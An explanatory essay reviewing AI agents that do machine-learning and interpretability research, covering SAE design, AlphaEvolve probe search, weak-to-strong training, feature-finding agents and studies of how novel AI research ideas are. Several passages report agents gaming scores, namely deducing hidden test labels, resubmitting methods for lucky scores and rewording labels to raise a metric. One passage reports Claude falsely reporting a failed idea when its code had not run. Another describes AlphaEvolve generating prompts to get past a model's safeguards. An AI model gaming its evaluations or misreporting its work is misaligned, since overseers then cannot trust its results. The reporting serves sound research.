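|---|---|
| Begin training with more active entries, then reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block some training signals between the nested sections | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin suggested |
| Correct the first code before using it | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to examples that the SAE rebuilds badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts; a very small gain |
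| Sort entries by how often they fire | Chanin |

### A second look at the input

The third change impressed Chanin most. An SAE's encoder computes all its codes in one pass, which causes errors when directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary has two entries, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. If the encoder measures how far the input lies along each direction, it gets 1 for the first entry and 0.6 for the second, which should be 0.

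An older technique, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), corrects such errors. It rebuilds the input from the current codes, adjusts the codes using the difference between the rebuilt input and the original, and sets small codes to zero. In the example, the two codes rebuild the input as (1.36, 0.48), which overshoots the original by (0.36, 0.48). This overshoot measures 0.36 along the first direction and 0.6 along the second. Subtracting 0.3 times those amounts lowers the codes to 0.89 and 0.42. If the SAE keeps only codes above 0.5, it sets the second code to zero, which removes the false alarm.

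ISTA can take many rounds. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun published a learned version, LISTA, which trains the weights used in each round so that a few rounds are enough. Claude found the paper online, made a single round of correction part of the SAE's encoder, and trained the encoder and dictionary together. It also combined the result with the Matryoshka design.

Running more than about three rounds made the SAE better at reconstructing activations but worse at finding the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same effect in another SAE, which picks its entries one at a time. An agent told to improve reconstruction would have kept adding rounds and moved away from the true features. Claude stopped at one round because the benchmark measured how well the SAE found those features.

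By the standard in the first section, this is a method change, because each entry is still a direction and Claude found a better way to detect when it is present. The combination was probably not new either, since one commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers had tried closely related algorithms in 2024. Claude's achievement was to connect two literatures that few people read together. Chanin, who knows SAEs well, hadn't heard of LISTA and thought the idea would be obvious to an expert in both fields.

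The results on real language models are less encouraging. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at a correction strength of 0.3, which had worked best on the benchmark, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't separate any benefit from noise. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing, and different measures often disagree. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the measures themselves, using the made-up features to compare ordinary SAEs with deliberately broken ones and with one that has the right answers built in.

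Claude's judgement was a weakness too. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It redid the test only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A false negative like this matters little when the idea is one small adjustment among dozens, but a new unit might get only one trial. Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes until Chanin pushed it towards something different.

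### Climbing noise

A commenter who had worked on a similar search at Google DeepMind warned that many gains from automated research are probably noise. If 100 equally good variants each get a score with some random error, the best of them will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, and with 2,500 variants, about 3.5. Chanin agreed that this had probably happened to some extent, but also suspected that Claude had overfitted its changes to one synthetic dataset. Overfitting seems more likely to explain most of the gain, because the gain was so large, and it would also explain the trouble on real models. Another commenter's agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which dropped any active entry whose removal didn't hurt the reconstruction.

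The DeepMind search had a better safeguard, because the researchers tested the chosen designs on kinds of text that the search had not used for scoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve try about 2,500 designs for a probe that uses a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their starting design took a weighted average over the whole text and missed 88% of attacks placed in very long texts, where thousands of harmless words outweigh a harmful passage.

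The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. The final design missed under 5% of the attacks in long texts. Both designs the team selected used much the same method, taking the highest score anywhere in the text instead of an average. The researchers had separately come up with this method themselves and called it MultiMax. However, taking a maximum is an old technique, and the selected designs are still probes.

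Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early improvement in the search to lucky random starts. The designs also gained less on the separate tests than they had in the search scores. Later programs came with comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", but such odd names are poor evidence of new concepts. They may have appeared because one of the prompts asked for crazy ideas.

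### Raising an alignment score

Anthropic gave agents more freedom in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The problem was how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

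The agents could write any code. One of their methods, called overlap density, keeps the training examples whose weak labels fit best with how the strong model already groups them. Wen and colleagues call it "alien". It combines four standard calculations, including whether an example's nearest neighbours have the same label. Most of the other methods were easy to understand. When the team tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the noise.

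People had also given each of the nine agents a different broad direction. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and made slower progress.

The same tendency appeared on a larger scale in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. They beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing results. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper.

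### Choosing good experiments

Agents may fail to find new concepts because they are poor at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests that skill separately by giving a model eight open-ended machine learning problems. The model designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes the code. If a human expert needs 40 hours on one graphics processor to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

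Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 against the best of the experts who tried each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. So the models have become much faster at matching an expert's results, but their lead beyond that point is growing more slowly.

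Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model with web access sort 540 of the final submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined published techniques, and a few changed the structure of a technique. None contained a part that wasn't already in the literature. The researchers checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions there either.

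The human experts' figures weaken this evidence against the agents, because none of the experts' submissions were invented, while 72% were combined, 20% were tuned and 8% were modified. Combining known techniques is probably the sensible strategy for anyone with 40 hours of computing and a clear score to improve. The result is better evidence about this kind of task than about what models can do.

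### What a score can reward

These cases mostly support the view that a search keeps a new unit only if the unit raises the search's score. A new unit can't raise the score on SynthSAEBench, because the scoring program compares each SAE entry with a single direction. The choice of score therefore fixed the unit of analysis before the search began, as the answer keys did for toy models.

What a search finds depends heavily on how it scores candidates. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. A score that penalises active numbers, as an SAE's training loss does, favours a separate entry for each day. A score could instead count the numbers needed to state how the model answers all 49 questions such as "two days from Monday is". Separate entries need a table of 49 answers, while the circle needs one angle, the step from each day to the next. The same search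 would then keep the circle, but only if whoever wrote the score had counted an angle as one part.

The learned reinforcement-learning rule fits this account well. The search scored it by the reward that agents earned, regardless of what their predictions meant, and the designers had not specified what the agents should predict. The search could therefore keep new quantities if they helped agents earn more reward.

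A suitable score is not enough for a search to find a new unit of analysis. DiscoPOP scored only the quality of the trained model's answers, and Wen and colleagues let their agents use any method that worked, but neither search found a new unit. In DiscoPOP, GPT-4 could write only a formula that took in four probabilities and returned a loss, so it had no way to introduce one. Wen and colleagues' agents, at Anthropic, had no such limit, but they came close to the maximum score with known techniques. A search may find a new unit only when it is given a problem on which the existing units visibly fail.

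People can get a concept from a search even if the score doesn't reward finding one. FunSearch's score counted only points, and the researchers noticed the symmetry by reading the code. Unlike a purely evolutionary search, an agent that reads its own results could in principle do the same.

### Who changes the score

If the score limits what a search can find, an agent that could improve how it is scored might find more. In most of these projects, people made those improvements. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and revising what they had asked for. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It sometimes wrote prompts so long that the servers crashed, because the score counted a missing response as a success, so the researchers corrected the score.

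Agents have exploited a score more often than they have improved it. Some agents in the weak-to-strong project worked out correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Changing the score can change what agents propose. Chen and colleagues chose to reward novelty by running two extra agents that could test a method only if another model judged it novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In broader tests of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

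The first of two more promising cases comes from the weak-to-strong project, where one agent wrote its own score for use inside its method. The method showed the strong model each pair of answers in both orders and rewarded it for confidently choosing the same answer each time, which required no correct labels. It closed 93% of the gap.

The other case comes from TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Both models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

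In both cases the agent had to work out how to measure success, and its measure was good enough to make progress. But each new measure was a proxy for a score that people had already chosen, and that score was the test of whether the proxy was any good. Chen and colleagues write that their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure has no benchmark to provide such a score.

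## What have interpretability agents produced so far?

Agents that explain networks usually have a narrower job than agents that improve a training method. Someone has nearly always decided which parts the explanation will use before the agent starts. The systems built so far differ mainly in what their designers let the agent decide. They range from simple systems, in which the agent describes one part that a person has picked, to Mechanist, the most ambitious, in which a person supplies only a topic.

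### Describing a feature

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. In the usual automated method, a language model reads some texts that activate a feature and writes a short label for it. *SAGE* (2025) uses agents to propose a description of an SAE feature, check it against activations and revise it in a loop. *NeuronScope* (2026) does the same for neurons.

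*Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that such a loop predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature had made no sense to the researchers until an agent explained that it marks conceptual parallelism. The researchers hope people could learn "AI-native" scientific concepts this way. Such a concept might be new to science, but it would be a new instance of a known unit, since the feature was already in the dictionary before the agent looked at it.

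In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from a similar loop. On 27 features, their agent averaged 81.6% on three automatic measures of explanation quality, compared with 83.8% for Delphi, a standard tool that writes each label in one go. Human interpretability experts scored 67.6%.

The low human score is probably due to the scoring method. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5% on one measure, while a human explanation that covered all three phrases scored 59%. The agent adapted to this scoring. For one feature, it tried 45 rewordings, trying to gain 2%, without investigating any further. It also rarely used its tool for changing a feature's strength and watching the output, because the results didn't raise its score. It needed that tool for the features that were easier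 to explain by what they make the model write next, which were about 15% of the total.

### Finding a feature

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which also looks for features worth explaining. For example, if a user asks for features related to Spanish, one agent builds a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature, then looks for columns with unusually high numbers in the Spanish rows. A second agent tests competing descriptions of the best candidates and ranks them on seven measures.

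One feature's first label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels correctly added that the texts were in informal French. A revised label ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label competed against up to four revisions, so a revision would win up to 80% of the time if all the labels were equally good and ranked at random. The chance level is lower when the revisions are near copies of each other, so revising may well help, but these win rates are poor evidence that it does.

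InterpAgent also worked on raw neurons, recovering some that people had identified by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando correctly conclude that it isn't tied to one kind of feature. But as with BACON, a person chooses the columns, and the procedure can't add one for a curve or a group of neurons.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of search. An agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese, and a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It writes texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The score averages three measures: how prominent the feature is on texts with the concept, how well it separates those texts from others, and how much more of the concept the model produces when researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations.

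Kimi K3, the best of ten agents, averaged 65.8 across 20 concepts, compared with 85.6 for features that experts chose. Agents nearly matched the experts at separating texts (92.9 for the best agent against 98.9) but were much worse at steering the model (31.5 against 57.8). Some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which may have widened the gap in steering scores.

Some errors came from misreading good experiments. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for Portuguese on one sentence in three languages, then submitted it even though the feature responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model did better with a candidate for cats, which it rejected after finding that the feature also fired on "Copycat killer" and working out that it detected the letters rather than the animal.

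The prominence measure depends on the experts' choice. If the experts' feature has an average rank of *e* among all features and the agent's has an average rank of *r*, the score is

100 × 2e / (r + e)

GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated Portuguese perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did. It scored only 4 for prominence because it ranked about 49 times further down the list than the experts' feature. Tan and colleagues argue that such a weak feature is unlikely to be the model's main representation of Portuguese. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what makes a good feature, and the agent had no part in making it.

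### Explaining a circuit

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that implement known programs. One of them outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

The agent HyVE receives a list of the parts in the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each part, it inspects activations, proposes a role and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the part. If the test fails, it can try again, up to a total of three rounds. Finally, it describes what the whole network does.

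Khan and colleagues had five labels for the parts' roles, such as "mapper" and "aggregator", but withheld them until HyVE had finished its analysis so that it could reason in its own terms. This design is unusually open, but HyVE chooses only how to describe the parts, which are still attention heads and MLPs.

The best model then chose the right label for 79% of the 163 parts. Simply guessing that every attention head is an aggregator and every MLP is a mapper would score 64%, assuming that all heads are either aggregators or routers, as the counts suggest. Two AI judges, whose ratings largely agreed with human ones, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks, which is a better sign of understanding.

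The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code intervened on only 15 of them, and for four others it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

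### Remembering the answer

An agent that reproduces a published circuit may have memorized it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but a version that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

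The best-known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, it listed individual attention heads and their roles from memory. This knowledge was not obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some roles wrong.

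Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing shuffled numbers into its experimental results. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the shuffled numbers made up more than 70% of the mixture. The drop shows that the agent was not relying on memory alone, but its steady performance at lower noise levels could have come from either memory or the real signal that remained.

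The published answers can be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 texts that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore suggest swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the output changes, a check that needs no human answers. If the heads do the same job, the swap should make little difference. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) use agents to check interpretability research against its code and data.

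### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) leaves much more to the agents. A person supplies a topic and can step in later. One agent proposes hypotheses, a second designs and runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. All four ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

The experiment agent has a library of 32 interpretability methods, with code and advice on what to do when each one fails. The hypothesis agent can search a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields and a knowledge graph of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work. The graph sorts studies by the part of the model they examine, the application and the method, which helps the agent find combinations that few people have tried. This is a good way to generate what Boden calls combinational ideas. It is a poor way to find a new unit, because a gap between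 known parts and known methods is easy to see in such a graph, while a kind of part that nobody has defined has no entry.

In one of the four case studies, Mechanist trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that another model judged safe, and trained a second model on those answers. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, up from 20.3% before training. This finding is about behaviour and did not require identifying parts inside the model. In another case study, Mechanist searched an existing SAE for a feature linked to a common protein shape, the alpha helix. Strengthening that feature in a model that writes DNA raised the predicted helix content from 43.8% to 56.6%.

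### A theory of belief

Wang and colleagues' "mechanism theory of belief" is the case study closest to a new concept. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. Models often mix up the two answers.

Mechanist looked for the cause in Pythia-1B, a small open language model. It ranked attention heads by how sensitive the correct answer's score was to their weights, then set the top-ranked heads to zero.

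| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on what is true | Accuracy on what James thinks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Setting random heads to zero changed little, and the model's predictions of ordinary text barely got worse. Mechanist concluded that models have separate "belief heads" for attributing beliefs and for keeping to the facts. It found similar heads in two other model families.

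The ablations are convincing evidence that these heads matter, but there is a simpler explanation of what they do. The test has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the information would score about 0.5. The scores of 0.34 and 0.21 mean that the model switched to the other answer. "Los Angeles" is in the prompt, so the model can answer the question about James by copying it and the question about reality by not copying it. The head in layer 4 might just copy, and the other three might suppress copying. Ablating random heads does not control for this. A better control would be to remove the head in layer 4 and test the model on a prompt with no believer in it, such as "The sign says Los Angeles. The sign says". If performance fell just as much on that prompt, "belief head" would be the wrong name.

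Mechanist also strengthened the heads to improve the models' answers, with net gains of 15.3, 8.8 and 3.5 percentage points in three sizes of Pythia. The intervention is useful, but it adds little support for the theory because the largest gain was in the smallest model, where the search had found no cleanly localised belief heads.

### A new unit or a new role?

Even if the theory is right, a belief head is a new role for an existing unit, the attention head, which engineers designed and researchers have studied for years. Mechanist defines the role and gives a way to measure it. For example, removing the heads must lower accuracy on one kind of question by at least 0.30 while lowering it on the others by no more than 0.10. Belief heads add to a list of roles that already included the "name mover" heads in the circuit for Mary and John. The distinction between what is true and what someone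 believes came from research on human psychology.

The larger models gave Mechanist a better opportunity to propose a new unit. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, keeping to the facts depended on 25 heads. If the same function takes three heads in one model and 25 in another, the head may be the wrong unit for describing it. Parameter decomposition had already revealed attention computations that span several heads. Mechanist kept the head as its unit and reported that the function becomes more distributed as models grow.

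Wang and colleagues report that Mechanist's hypotheses are more novel than those of Claude Code and an earlier system, AI Scientist. Each system used Claude Opus 4.8 to write ten hypotheses in each of four areas. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability. Three human experts also rated Mechanist favourably, but for reliability in a different test, in which the systems designed experiments to check the claims of 16 recent papers. No person rated the novelty of the hypotheses. The language model was asked about new mechanisms and predictions, which a hypothesis can propose without introducing a new unit of analysis.

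### Looking for a counterexample

A few systems come closer to producing a unit that wasn't among their inputs. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model sorted SAE features into "Meta-Features", groups that were more informative than their members. NeuronScope's agents split a neuron's mixed responses into simpler components. In both cases, people had decided to look for groups or components, and the models determined what each one contained.

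The closest that agents have come to inventing a new unit is in work on scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes two AI agents that tested dozens of ideas about curved structures, or manifolds, in the model and found a manifold that follows the development of blood cells. The researchers then did the detailed analysis themselves. The structure was real and nobody had pointed the agents to it, but they were looking for manifolds from the start, so the type of unit was not new.

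Related projects searched more widely. The agents in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about loops, curvature and other geometry. The agents in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) tested 183 hypotheses and dropped any line of work after two negative results in a row. That rule saves computing time, but it would probably make agents drop a new unit too early. A new unit may need a new way of measuring before it gives any positive result, and sparse features took people several years to develop.

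| System | Unit supplied | Left to the agents | Result | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | SAE feature | Test texts, wording | Description | Prediction of activations |
| InterpAgent | SAE feature or neuron | Texts, choice of feature, wording | Features with descriptions | Seven automatic measures |
| *SAEScientist-Bench* | SAE feature | Texts, choice of feature | One feature | Prominence, separation, steering |
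| HyVE | Heads and MLPs in a given circuit | Hypotheses, tests | Role of each part | Known programs |
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | Heads and MLPs in a given circuit | Hypotheses, tests | Groups of parts with roles | Published explanations, weight swaps |
| Mechanist | Any part its 32 methods cover | Hypothesis, method, experiments | Belief heads, among others | Ablations, AI and human ratings |
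| scGPT agents | Manifold | Biological target, data, fitting method | Blood-cell manifold | Preset statistical tests |

No published work by agents appears to define a kind of unit that people hadn't already given them. Hardly any of these agents had a reason to try, which weakens the evidence that they can't. Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) similarly proposes an agent that would choose among existing methods for interpreting and editing a model. Goodfire's agents run more open-ended experiments through a tool called Scribe.

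Papers written by AI could also contain an unnoticed counterexample. Agents4Science, held in 2025, was the first scientific conference to require an AI as the main author. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research ideas that AI agents tried, three of which failed. The fourth became a paper accepted at the conference, on detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The method used only the model's outputs, so it needed no internal units.

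## How original are research ideas written by AI?

Expert reviewers may not reliably recognise whether an AI-written paper introduces a new unit of analysis. In 2024, expert reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but in 2025 other experts traced some of those ideas to published papers.

### Blind ratings

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared project proposals by 49 researchers in language processing with proposals by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher proposed a project on one of seven topics, such as measuring how sure a model is of its answers. For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote every human and AI proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance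 at telling the AI proposals from the human ones.

Reviewers who didn't know whether an idea came from an AI or a human gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three different tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top or bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

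### Looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the original work. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals from a slightly smaller version of the 2024 agent, on twelve topics including mechanistic interpretability. The other 14 were published examples, four from the 2024 study and ten from AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

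A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and 4 if a large portion of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if we include cases where they couldn't reach the authors. The experts thought only two documents were completely original.

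People who expect to find copying tend to find it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Those authors aren't neutral either, since they may like to see their work as the origin of someone else's. The 24% is evidence that AI ideas are often derivative, but the study's biggest gap is that it included no human-written proposals, so we can't tell whether AI ideas are more derivative than people's.

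### One proposal, step by step

One of the published examples from 2024, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how sure a language model is of an answer. All three reviewers gave it 6 out of 10 for novelty, and one had looked for an earlier version of the idea and found none. In the 2025 study, it scored 5 for overlap with *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023).

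To compare the two methods, we can ignore the names and write down what each step takes in and what it produces.

| Step | The 2024 proposal | Lin and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answers | Generate several "solution attempts" | Sample several responses |
| Two answers to a number | Ask the language model how well they support each other | Ask a smaller model whether one implies the other |
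| Numbers to a graph | Build a "resonance graph" | Build a weighted adjacency matrix |
| Graph to a score | Compute a "resonance score" from how central each answer is | Add up each answer's links, or use a related measure |
| Score to a probability | Calibrate on questions with known answers | Calibrate on questions with known answers |

An adjacency matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of points in a graph is linked, so the third step is the same in both.

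Suppose a model answers a question about a train three times, saying 150 miles twice and 120 miles once. The two 150-mile answers have an agreement score of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the third, and each answer scores 1 with itself. One measure that Lin and colleagues use averages each answer's three scores. This gives 0.67 for each 150-mile answer and 0.40 for the 120-mile answer, so 150 miles warrants more confidence.

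For this step, the proposal suggests PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. In its simplest form, PageRank gives each answer its share of all the links, which here is 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, so the order stays the same. But the shares always add up to 1, so three answers get a third each whether they all agree completely or all disagree equally. Used alone, the proposal's new formula therefore can't show whether a model is confident or confused.

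Unlike the 2023 method, the proposal deals with multi-step reasoning instead of short answers, and it varies the prompts to get more diverse attempts. A generous reviewer could call it a modest extension, but the 2023 authors agreed that it matched their method.

The match doesn't show how Claude arrived at the proposal. Claude may have seen the 2023 paper in training, or it may have combined the same ideas independently. An independent proposal would be psychologically novel in Boden's sense and would reflect well on the model's ability, but it would still add very little to the field.

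### Why the match is hard to see

A search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find a paper that calls the same thing an adjacency matrix. The 2024 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and judged quality as well as novelty.

The source may also come from a field the reviewer doesn't follow. For example, without the reference to a 2010 paper, David Chanin could easily have thought Claude's change to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was original.

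Software does not yet reliably detect unoriginal proposals. The 2024 agent had a filter that turned each proposal into search queries, collected up to 100 papers, and had Claude compare the proposal with the ten closest. The filter removed about 1% of proposals. To find out where such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether two models could detect them.

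| What the checker had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they were given the original, so finding the original is the harder part. The 89% score may overstate their ability, because every proposal in the test was a copy and a checker that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a system for searching the literature, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

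Finding sources has since become a research problem of its own, and *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition on it. The instructions in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) are a good model for human checkers. Each annotator gets an idea with the 20 most similar earlier papers and decides whether any of them has both the same core problem and the same core approach. If none does, the annotator checks whether one of them already contains any single contribution of the idea. A minor detail missing from the earlier papers doesn't make an idea new. This method compares structure instead of wording, but it only works if the real source is among the 20.

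### After a hundred hours of work

Si and colleagues had planned from the start to test the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose topics and then received an idea at random. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

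| Score out of 10 | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that the AI scores fell more is much stronger.

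Effectiveness scores predictably changed once there were results. The fall in novelty scores is more interesting, because the ideas had hardly changed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the researchers altered about three experimental details per project and none of the algorithms. Reviewers now had a paper and working code, and they spent 53 minutes on each review instead of 32. An idea like a "resonance graph" probably seems less original once a reader can see the few lines of code that compute it.

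### Novelty judges in 2026

Most of the ideas in these three studies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now far behind the best, so the rates of copying could be quite different today. Those rates have also become harder to check well, because many projects now have a language model judge novelty, as Mechanist's designers did.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges. In the main comparison, each judge saw two ideas from the same research area. One came from a highly rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other in one attempt, without looking at any literature.

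The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one version, the researchers told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they left that out and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 53 points to below half. When the judges compared two idea generators, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, so a claim that one system has more novel ideas than another may depend on a sentence in the prompt.

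Access to earlier papers helped the judges less than one would expect. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after seeing a separate paper on each concept. Another recognised an idea as a mixture of known parts, then called it novel after comparing it with the papers a search returned. The first mistake is especially worrying for new units, since many of them combine ideas already published.

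Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 of the pairs blind. The professor preferred the human idea every time and thought none of the AI ideas was novel. This study and the 2024 one made nearly opposite comparisons, which helps explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The 2024 study compared the best of thousands of AI ideas with human ideas that were mostly thought up on the spot, while this one compared an AI's first attempt with some of the best human papers of the year. The strongest AI judge had also got most of the professor's 30 pairs wrong.

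### Many ideas of the same kind

An idea can look original by itself and still be one of many similar ones. The 2024 agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though its prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked it not to repeat them.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) made a much larger comparison with newer models. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and for each one identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then proposed a new idea from the same earlier papers. Another model sorted the reasons for each project into seven kinds, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, or a need to connect separate lines of work.

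Connecting separate work was the main reason for 12% of the human ideas and for 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. Chen and colleagues measured the overall spread with normalised entropy, where *p* is the share of ideas of each kind:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₇ log p₇) / log 7

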